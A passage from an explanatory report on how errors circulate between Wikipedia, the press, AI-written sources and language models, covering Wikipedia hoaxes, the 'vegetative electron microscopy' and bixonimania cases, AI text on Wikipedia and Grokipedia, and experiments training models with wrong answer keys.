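4. Other writers now have a real source, so they repeat the claim too, and the citations multiply.

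Nobody after the first step needs to act in bad faith. The readers are right to flag the claim, and the editor follows Wikipedia's policy by looking for a published source. But the error then gains a citation when it should have been removed.

### A middle name, a toaster and an aardvark

A false Wikipedia edit can gain a supporting press citation within days. On Sunday, February 8, 2009, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous prankster added "Wilhelm" to the ten first names in his Wikipedia article. The tabloid Bild printed the longer name above its front-page headline on Monday, according to The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media*, and Spiegel Online and many other outlets also used it. A Wikipedia editor removed the extra name, but somebody restored it and cited one of the press stories, as Techdirt's *Wikipedia's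 Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) reported that Thursday. The prankster had confessed on Tuesday in a guest post for a media-criticism site, and the newspapers soon printed corrections.

Spiegel Online admitted that its writer had checked the name only against Wikipedia, although the news agency DPA, an independent source, had sent out the correct version. But a program that counted news sites that Monday would have found plenty of support for "Wilhelm", all of it from one edit.

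The hoax about the toaster's inventor lasted much longer. On February 6, 2012, a university lecturer warned a class not to rely on Wikipedia, and said a friend had named himself there as the inventor. During the lecture, a student called Alex replaced the false name with that of the friend sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters, who had supposedly built the first electric toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. BBC's *Alan MacMasters* reports that the Daily Mirror soon listed the toaster among great British inventions, and that a year later Alex gave MacMasters his own Wikipedia article, illustrated with a photograph of Alex edited to look Victorian.

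Alex kept adding details, such as a role in lighting the London Underground. When the media repeated one, he cited their report in the article. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor, a Scottish primary school held a day in his memory, and in 2018 the Bank of England included him on a long list of scientists who might appear on the £50 note.

In July 2022 a 15-year-old named Adam thought that the photograph in the Wikipedia article looked edited and said so on Reddit. Members of a forum that scrutinizes Wikipedia spread the post, and within 24 hours Wikipedia's editors had nominated the article for deletion. The error had gone undetected for more than ten years. Anyone who checked the footnotes would have found news reports, books and websites that agreed with the article. The BBC's reporter asked toaster collectors and museum curators who did invent the toaster. Several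 credited the first commercially successful model to Frank Shailor of General Electric, who applied for a patent in 1909.

A false nickname for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, has proved even harder to get rid of. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, wrote in Wikipedia that coatis are also known as Brazilian aardvarks. He assumed that somebody would notice the missing citation and remove the phrase. About a year later, he found it on hundreds of other websites. British newspapers and books from the universities of Chicago and Cambridge also repeated it. According to Wikipedia's article *Brazilian aardvark*, nobody had used the phrase online before his edit. When Eric Randall told the story in The New Yorker in May 2014, Wikipedia's coati article cited a 2010 Telegraph report for the nickname. Editors then removed it.

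By then people really were using the name. Wiktionary's entry for *Brazilian aardvark* quotes a 2013 headline from an English local paper about an escaped coati, "Brazilian aardvark on the loose in Marlow". Unlike a wrong date, a false claim about what people call an animal can become true if enough people believe it.

One well-known case concerns a date, and it resembles the dukedom of Châtellerault more closely than any of the pranks. In 2009, somebody wrote in Wikipedia that Casio released its F-91W digital watch in 1991. The correct year is 1989. A BBC article repeated the mistake in 2011, which made it hard to remove because editors usually treat the BBC as reliable. People who asked primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but Wikipedia's policy gives a published source more weight than a private reply. Editors restored the correct year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station,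 covered the mistake in 2019 and gave them a source to cite.

| False claim | Entered Wikipedia | Cited back | How it came to light | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guttenberg has the name "Wilhelm" | February 2009 | Within four days, from a press story | The prankster confessed | Printed copies and published corrections |
| Alan MacMasters invented the toaster | February 2012 | Repeatedly, by the hoaxer | A teenager doubted a photograph in 2022 | More than a dozen books |
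| Coatis are called Brazilian aardvarks | July 2008 | By May 2014, from a newspaper | The New Yorker told the story in 2014 | A dictionary entry and real use of the name |
| Casio released the F-91W in 1991 | 2009 | After 2011, from a BBC article | People checked primary sources | A correction that cites a report on the error |

These cases prove that an error can pass from a reference work into published articles and back as a citation, and the dates of the edits and articles document most of the steps. They can't show how often this happens, because only discovered cases are on record. Fifty exposed cases would mean 100 in total if investigators find half of them, but 5,000 if they find 1%.

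The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Three of the four in the table were pranks, and a prankster knows the claim is false, remembers making the edit and can confirm the story to a reporter. An editor who mistypes a date without noticing can't do this. Newspapers also write about pranks because they tend to be funny. Honest errors in dull articles may well be more common, but the case reports don't show whether they are.

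### Errors that passed through language models

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in published research, although no such technique exists. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent papers under a pseudonym pointed it out online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer with the same hobby, searched for the phrase and found it in more papers.

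Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" is in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right one, so a program that reads straight across the page joins them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, identified two papers from the 1950s, both in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, where scanning had produced this kind of mistake. They also found the phrase in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

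The researchers tested whether language models had picked up the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still produced it. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is public about each model's training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a vast collection of text copied from the web.

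This is good evidence that a scanning error got into the models, but weaker evidence that the models put it into papers. The 2017 and 2019 papers are older than GPT-3, so a translation mistake is enough to produce the phrase without a language model, and most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran. Others may have copied the wording from earlier papers. Retraction Watch describes the phrase as a "fingerprint" of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research and reuse text with or without AI. The phrase became more common in the 2020s as the use of language models grew, but many other possible causes grew over the same period.

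The test also made the phrase easy to produce. A model that has memorized a badly scanned page will complete a passage from that page with the same mistake. The mistake would affect a new paper if the model repeated it when a chemist asked for help with a methods section, but there the model might still write "scanning electron microscopy".

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Springer Nature had retracted one in 2024, and the publisher MDPI had corrected another to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended a third. The journal's editor-in-chief said the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper had used the method on cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

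Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" that is nearly impossible to remove. That seems too strong for an error that people have already found. The Problematic Paper Screener, which searches 130 million articles every week, now flags it, and a developer can test a new model for it in minutes. Their worry makes more sense for mistakes that don't look strange. A wrong year for a dukedom looks just like the right one, so nothing about it would alert a reader.

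#### A disease that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how information gets into language models. In early 2024 she and her colleagues invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, papers that authors post online without peer review.

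The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. *Bixonimania* (2024) names the nonexistent researchers Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep as authors, describes its participants as "made-up individuals", and credits part of its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The science is also absurd. The paper gives blue light wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which are mostly green, yellow and red, and assigns some participants skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

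In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of the chatbots' answers were to questions that named the disease, which makes the mistake easier, and others were to questions about symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that a chatbot would first go through causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggest bixonimania only after ruling them out.

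She attributes the answers largely to training on Common Crawl, but the dates complicate that account. *Bixonimania* went online on May 6, 2024, so it can't have been the source of anything a chatbot wrote in April. The blog posts or the other preprint could have been, but developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it, and these answers came within weeks or a few months of the first posts. A chatbot that searches the web while it answers could have found the posts right away. If that is what happened, the invented disease was in the search results rather than the model's weights, and removing the pages would have largely solved the problem.

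The invented disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. Those with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. The paper's discussion of possible causes calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the fake preprint. This supported the paper's argument by linking screen use to dark circles. Cureus later retracted the paper, according to Nurse.org's *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*.

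Anyone who cited the Cureus paper before then would have had a peer-reviewed source for bixonimania, even though the only basis for the disease was the hoax. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation also made language models more inclined to treat the disease as real. That is plausible and would make the sourcing circular, but in the interview she offered no comparison of the models' answers before and after the paper appeared. It is also not known how Banchhor and colleagues found the preprint, which could have been through a chatbot or an ordinary search. The case therefore shows that an invented claim moved from the web to chatbots and from a preprint to a journal, but it does not show that the claim moved from a chatbot to the journal.

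The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on April 10, 2026, 23 months after posting it. Wikipedia now has an article describing bixonimania as a fake, so a verifier with a recent snapshot could refute the claim. A verifier with a 2024 snapshot would probably find nothing about it.

### Wrong labels in protein databases

Biology has a longer record of copied errors, which arose without a hoax. Gilks and colleagues modelled how one wrong label in a protein database can spread to many entries. In 2009, Schnoes and colleagues measured error rates for six large groups of enzymes. In some major databases, the group averages ranged from 5% to 63%, according to the review *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources*.

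Schnoes and colleagues checked only families that biologists already understood well. Checking a less familiar group requires laboratory work. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) reports such a test for a single class of enzymes, EC 1.1.3.15 in the standard catalog. The researchers selected 122 representative sequences and measured what the enzymes did. Some did not carry out the reaction on their label, and the team confirmed four other reactions among them. From these results and the similarities between sequences, they inferred that at least 78% of the class may be mislabeled.

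The 78% figure covers only one class, so it is weak evidence about databases in general. But it shows how misleading agreement between entries can be. A biologist who looked up a protein in this class would have found hundreds of similar sequences with the same label, but few of those labels were based on experiments. Testing the enzymes provided evidence independent of the database, as the royal letters would for the dukedom.

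Programs that predict protein function are now trained on these databases, so they learn to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones. Biologists have started to check the predictions by hand. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) checked one program's predictions for more than 450 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*. They found that such programs can assign known functions to closely related proteins but largely fail to predict functions absent from their training data.

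In one of the disputed predictions, the program gave the protein YciO the function of TsaC, an enzyme it resembles. Database software makes the same mistake when it infers too much from a resemblance, but this doesn't prove that the program copied a particular wrong label. Genetics provided a check that didn't rely on resemblance. *E. coli* dies without TsaC even when it still has YciO, which would be hard to explain if the two proteins did the same job.

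## AI-written text in Wikipedia and in the sources it cites

The cases of vegetative electron microscopy and bixonimania suggest how an error can pass through language models, but individual cases can't show how much AI text Wikipedia contains. Researchers estimate the amount using detectors, which are programs that judge from the wording whether a model wrote a passage. AI text can enter Wikipedia directly, when an editor pastes it into an article, or indirectly, when an editor cites a website that a model wrote.

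### How much new text comes from models

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) used two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars, to test 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. Binoculars measures how surprising a text is to one language model, then divides that by how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

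Detectors sometimes flag human writing, so the researchers also tested 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when few people wrote with language models. They set each detector to flag only about 1% of these older articles. At that setting, GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%. Subtracting the 1% of expected false alarms leaves 4.36%.

This is a lower bound, because the detectors also miss some AI text. If F is the share of articles flagged, b the false-alarm rate and d the share of AI-written articles that the detector catches, the true share of AI-written articles is

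x = (F − b) / (d − b)

With F at 5.36% and b at 1%, the answer depends heavily on d:

| Share of AI-written articles the detector catches (d) | True share of new articles written by AI (x) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4% |
| 75% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 8.9% |
| 25% | 18.2% |

Brooks and colleagues did not try to estimate d, because they had no collection of Wikipedia articles that they knew to be AI-written. But false alarms can't explain the result. Both detectors flagged 45 of the new articles, and if their flags were unrelated, they would have agreed on only about five. They shared no false alarms among the older articles.

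IEEE Spectrum's *Inside Wikipedia's Cleanup of AI-Generated Content* (October 2026) reported that Pangram, a newer detector, found AI text in about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. These figures are much higher than the earlier 4.36%, partly because they include drafts, many of which never become articles.

Pangram rarely flags human prose by mistake. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, report that its latest version flagged only two of 20,100 control pages. It is more likely to miss AI text that has been disguised. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on scientific abstracts that AI had rewritten. After a further rewording to make them sound more human, over 96% got past Pangram and GPTZero. The drop from 20% to about 15% could therefore mean that people were adding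 less AI text to Wikipedia, or that they were hiding it better.

Brooks and colleagues read the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged and found that some were well organized and had good citations, apparently because someone who knew the subject had used a model as a writing aid. Three were declared translations. Eight advertised something, such as a winery or a country house for sale. Another eight pushed a political view. One user changed the result of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and an hour later created a new article about the conflict. Wikipedia's editors have since removed that user's flagged articles.

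### Real sources that don't support the claim

Wiki Education, an American nonprofit, teaches students and academics to write for Wikipedia and brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how staff ran 3,078 new articles written since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178 (5.8%). None of the flagged articles predated the launch of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the 178 by hand.

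They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, a problem that is harder to see because the article cites a real and relevant source for something the source does not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation had this fault.

A claim that fails verification can still be true, so the two-thirds figure is not an error rate. At a panel in September 2026, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) quotes Oliver Wunsch, an art historian, who had found some failure of this kind in every piece of flagged student work. People also cite carelessly, and Wiki Education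 did not report the same check on articles that Pangram had passed, so the figure has no baseline for comparison.

The verifier in a factuality reward doesn't check the sources an article cites, so it will accept an unsupported sentence as readily as a well-sourced one. Human editors can read those sources, but a plausible footnote gives them little reason to. Wiki Education's staff thought that most of the text they eventually removed looked fine on a quick reading.

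Since fall 2025, Wiki Education has checked its participants' edits with Pangram in near real time and emailed anyone whose text is flagged. Based on the earlier trend, it had expected about 25% of participants that term to add AI text to live articles, but Pangram detected only 5% doing so. *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, Wiki Education's July 2026 update, reports that the flagged share of the text students add has fallen each term since its peak in spring 2025, to just above 10%. Most of the flagged text is in drafts and exercises, not live articles.

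The timing suggests the emails and training helped. But there was no control group, and students who know their work is checked with a detector have a reason to reword what a chatbot gives them. Wiki Education acknowledges it has no good way to measure the AI text Pangram misses.

A few of the alerts occurred, unexpectedly, because students had copied an AI-written section of an existing Wikipedia article into a practice page to improve it. These few cases are direct evidence that AI text in Wikipedia can become the starting point for more Wikipedia text.

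### Rules and cleanup

Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair such text. According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), the project's guide recommends starting with suspicious wording, then checking whether the citations support the text, and then looking through the same editor's other recent contributions. In an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*, volunteers found AI-written passages that cited real but irrelevant German and French publications. The French one was about a different species.

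Checking AI-written claims against their cited sources takes far longer than generating the text. One volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for mismatches between the two, but it also makes mistakes.

English Wikipedia's rules have become stricter in three steps. In August 2025, editors gave administrators the power to delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that because people can produce bogus articles quickly, editors need to be able to delete them just as quickly. The power covers only articles with clear signs that nobody reviewed the AI output, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user left in the text, and a high score from an AI detector is not enough.

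That limit is sensible. In the 2024 survey, GPTZero flagged only 1% of human articles, but about 18% of its flags would have been false alarms because human articles far outnumbered AI-written ones. But the rule removes only the careless cases, so an article with tidy prose and real but irrelevant sources would remain.

On November 24, 2025, Wikipedia adopted a guideline that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover AI text added to existing articles. In March 2026, editors voted 44 to 2 for a broader guideline that bans adding chatbot text to any article but still permits minor copyediting and AI-assisted translation.

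Translation is the more important exception, because a translated article brings over dozens of claims and footnotes at once. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes problems with articles from the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. Editors found translations with swapped sources or sources unrelated to the text. The translators had been using xAI's chatbot Grok, and OKA switched after finding ChatGPT and Claude more accurate in its own tests. Wikipedia's editors decided against a general ban on OKA's work, but a translator who gets four valid warnings in six months for text that fails verification now risks a block without further notice.

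These rules apply only to the English edition, since each language edition makes its own. They also cover only what editors write. Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that the encyclopedia would not let AI edit articles, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026). But an editor who writes every word can still take facts from a page that a model wrote.

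### AI-generated news sites as references

The best evidence that Wikipedia cites AI-generated sources on a large scale comes from French Wikipedia. The technology news site Next keeps a database of French-language news sites whose content appears to be mostly AI-generated. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), a notice from a French research-information service, reports that a November 2026 search of French Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites.

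Next's journalists identify the sites by eye, so the count depends on their judgment. According to *IA et faux médias*, a joint statement by Next and the association Wikimédia France (Truong, 2026), Next gave Wikipedia's volunteers a list in 2025 of just over 800 such sites cited in French articles, and the volunteers' checks found no false positives. The database grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Part of that growth may come from better searching, since readers have reported more than 5,000 suspected sites through a browser extension that Next released.

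An editor looking for a source can easily come across an AI-generated news site. GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a press release from an association of French online publishers, reports that nearly 40% of people in France visit such sites each month, up from 25% six months earlier. The latest figure covers 232 sites, which Next selected from those that rank high in Google Discover or that Microsoft's MSN portal recommends.

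The 30,000 references appear in at most about 1% of French Wikipedia's roughly 2.7 million articles, and the claims they support are not all false. Many of the sites probably paraphrase real news stories, so the facts may be right even though the site adds no independent support. Some of the cited pages may also predate the sites' use of AI. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company that bought legitimate news sites and turned them into AI content farms. A citation to an article that a reporter wrote before such a sale would still point to a site now in the database.

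The references do not show circular sourcing either, though Wikipedia's edit histories make it possible to check for it. Someone could draw 500 of the references at random, check whether each cited page supports the claim, look for the claim in a human-written source, and compare the dates. The margin of error would be about four percentage points, small enough to distinguish a minor problem from a serious one.

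The French search does establish that editors often accept AI-written sites as sources. In the imagined case of the Châtellerault date, this happened when an editor found the travel guide and cited it.

Cleaning up will be slow. In December 2026, volunteers set out to deal with 31 of the sites in 31 days. If they started with the most cited sites, they could remove a good share of the references. But at that pace, all 2,187 would take six years, and Next adds dozens more to its database every week. Wikimédia France and Next also plan to block such sites before editors can cite them, which seems more promising.

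#### Where the AI text is

The French sites are part of a wider change. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and counted only pages with a reasonable amount of text. Their statistical model corrects for false alarms and missed AI text, much like the formula above, but uses separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site.

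The AI text is unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many well-connected sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, which include Wikimedia's own, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Government and university sites also had less of it than commercial ones. The researchers cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local outlets.

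Editors of an article on a famous subject can choose among major, well-edited sources. An article on a village or a minor athlete may depend on a local paper and a club's website, the kinds of sources where AI text is most common. Errors in the ground truth can also do the most harm on these obscure subjects. However, the figures include pages that a person wrote and a model only polished, so a page with AI text is not necessarily unreliable.

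### Small-language editions

Wikipedia exists in more than 300 languages, and many editions have only a few active editors. Automatically generated text was common in some of them long before ChatGPT. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, notes that programs generated over half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions. In Egyptian Arabic, one user generated more than a million articles of disputed quality.

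Much of this older text comes from programs that put facts from a database, such as a town's name and population, into a fixed sentence pattern. The results are dull but can be accurate. Machine translation, by contrast, can produce words that no speaker would use or that have the wrong meaning.

Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations (*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, September 2025). The man who managed the Greenlandic edition found that people who did not speak the language had written nearly all of it. He asked Wikipedia to close the edition, and it agreed.

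The volunteers' figures are estimates. The feedback loop the volunteers describe is short and doesn't depend on a cited source. For some small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text online, so developers use it to train translation systems. Well-meaning people then use those systems to write more Wikipedia articles. A mistranslated word in the Fulfulde edition goes into the next system's training data as an example of correct Fulfulde, and there is little other text to outweigh it, unlike in English, which has billions of good sentences.

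Here the errors are mostly in the language, not the facts. They can still become entrenched, because only readers who know the language well could spot them, and the editions with the most machine translation tend to have the fewest such readers.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia comes closer than any other project to having one company run the whole loop. xAI launched the online encyclopedia in October 2025, and its model Grok writes the articles. Many articles carry a notice that they are adapted from Wikipedia.

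That June, Musk had described a larger plan in which xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. He complained that models learn from too much uncorrected garbage. That is a reasonable complaint, since volunteers leave many errors in place for years and AI can find them, as Bayer's test of featured articles showed. A model that could correct every article overnight would fix errors far faster than volunteers can.

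Grok would determine what counts as an error. If it has learned the wrong date of 1492 for the dukedom, it will leave that date alone or change a correct 1515 to match, and retraining would then make it more likely to repeat 1492. Yi and colleagues' model of retraining under a biased verifier predicts this outcome. In Bayer's test, a person rejected GPT-5's false alarms before they reached Wikipedia. 404 Media argues that Grokipedia is prone to errors because no person vets what Grok writes.

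Soon after Grokipedia launched, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared nearly all of it with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Grokipedia's articles were much longer, but a lot of their content closely followed Wikipedia, including in articles without the notice. The largest differences were in articles on elected officials and controversial topics. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars, which is known for conspiracy theories.

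This study examines similarity and sources. It does not assess accuracy, since an article can cite a poor source for a true statement. Where Grokipedia follows Wikipedia closely, it should be about as accurate as Wikipedia, which is a strength for most subjects. But it will also repeat Wikipedia's mistakes, and a verifier that searches the web could then find the same wrong date in both encyclopedias and treat the agreement as confirmation.

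Other companies' chatbots have also used Grokipedia as a source. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times while answering just over a dozen questions, on subjects such as Iranian institutions and a British historian. Text from one company's model can therefore reach another company's users within months, through search and without any training. The newspaper chose the questions, so its test doesn't measure how often ordinary users see such citations.

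### Whether later models have changed

Detectors and reference counts show that AI text is in Wikipedia and in the sources it cites. The claim that this text has made later models less accurate is an inference. Visokay and colleagues write that earlier language models increasingly shape newer ones because developers train on the web, but they measured web pages and did not test any models. Musk's plan is likewise evidence of xAI's intentions but doesn't establish how retraining affected Grok.

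The inference is easier to accept for style than for facts. A model trained on millions of AI-written pages will probably pick up their common phrases, since these recur across subjects. A false date in the history of one dukedom recurs only if other pages copy it. Developers also filter their training text, and they may leave out the content farms that worry Wikipedia's editors.

The date of the Wikipedia snapshot matters a great deal for a factuality reward. KnowRL checks claims against a snapshot from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, whereas AI use among Wiki Education's students peaked in spring 2025. The 2023 snapshot contains relatively little AI text, but it also lacks every correction made since.

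English Wikipedia has more than 7 million articles and gains about 500 a day, or some 180,000 a year. As a rough estimate, if models write 5% of the new articles, AI articles add about 0.13% to the encyclopedia each year, and if they write 20%, about 0.5%. The earlier illustration of errors feeding back assumed that AI text adds 5% a year. If it adds 0.5% and editors correct 5% of errors a year, the share of claims that are wrong because of AI text settles at 0.4% instead of 8%. Even if a fifth of the AI text's claims were new errors, rather than the 4% assumed earlier, that share would settle at about 2%.

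The calculation leaves out AI text pasted into existing articles and AI-written sources cited for human-written sentences. It also counts every article equally, though new articles tend to be short. Even so, a runaway loop in English looks unlikely at the present rate. In an edition where half the text is machine translation and three or four volunteers make all the corrections, the same formula has no stable solution, because errors are added faster than the volunteers can remove them.

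## Training experiments: what models learn from wrong rewards and false documents

The most direct way to find out what a wrong answer key does to a model is to train the model with one. Many researchers have done this since 2025, but nearly always in mathematics or programming, where they know the right answers and can add a measured amount of error to the key. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi found that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's open Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. None of the 16 training studies in their main comparison concerns encyclopedic facts.

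### Random errors

Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Ang Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that right answers earned nothing and wrong ones earned a point. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. When half of the rewards were reversed, it learned nothing, as theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed when 30% were reversed, where theory predicts only slower learning.

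Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, got similar results on programming tasks. Flipping the rewards for whole groups of answers up to 15% of the time left the best score within two points of the score with clean rewards. But they drew new errors each time a question came up again. They acknowledge that this leaves out a verifier's persistent blind spots, and a wrong page in a frozen corpus creates one.

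Some experiments fix the wrong answers in advance but choose them at random. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), the researchers changed official answers by random amounts of up to 10. Training still worked well with 60% of the answers wrong, but with 90% wrong it worked less well than training on a single problem with a correct answer. The model would probably never have given most of these random answers, so their main effect was to make those questions useless for training.

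### Errors that stay the same

Errors do more harm when they match mistakes the model already makes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems with an answer key made up entirely of wrong answers the same model had produced earlier. It then scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a copy trained with a correct key, and no better than a copy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

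The average loss in test scores grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers in the key were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. The model also earned 149% more reward from the wrong answer key than from a correct one, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes that people had made in good faith, which are closer to errors in an encyclopedia. BIRD is a dataset for teaching models to turn ordinary questions into database queries. When they checked 600 of its official answers, they had to correct 372 (62%). Five models trained on the original answers were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. But that error rate is far higher than anyone has found in Wikipedia, so Wikipedia's errors should reduce average accuracy much less.

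Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested the prediction that training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems with two kinds of wrong answer in the key. Its average score on six tests was 24.8% before training and as follows afterwards:

| Share of the key that is wrong | Score if the model never gives the wrong answers | Score if it sometimes does |
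|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The second kind is worse in every row, but the two differ little between 30% and 70%. The difference was larger on three tests outside mathematics, where the scores at 70% were 54.7% for the first kind and 46.7% for the second. Yang, Zhu and colleagues took the second kind of wrong answer from the model's latest attempts, so it could change during training. An error in a snapshot stays fixed, so it might do more harm than the table shows.

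The outcome also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct training answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama models did worse once 50% were wrong. In mathematics, Llama learned to match wrong answers almost as fast as correct ones, which suggests it was memorizing. Its written reasoning often failed to support its final answers, even when they were right. Learning a fact such as the date of a dukedom is closer to memorizing than to reasoning, so Llama's results may be the better guide for facts.

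A verifier's error rate before training can be a poor predictor of how much it will harm the model. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, the models stopped improving too early. They then had the verifier accept near misses on one side only, either too high or too low. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, yet the models ended up worse, apparently because it pushed every answer in the same direction. An old snapshot can also have one-sided errors, since its figures for growing populations are mostly too low.

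The damage can compound if the model supplies its own answer key. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Its performance improved at first and then fell sharply, while its answer key became less and less accurate. When the researchers left out the questions where the key was wrong, performance stayed stable. This is the closest experimental counterpart to letting a company's model rewrite an encyclopedia and then retraining it on the result, though here the key changed during a single training run.

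### Why "Spurious Rewards" does not apply to facts

A result in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) seems to contradict all this. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding the model for matching a key of wrong answers also raised its score.

Part of that last result came from a flaw in the key. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of its supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. After a full check, they removed 16.4% of the key, leaving the 12,769 problems they used in their own experiment.

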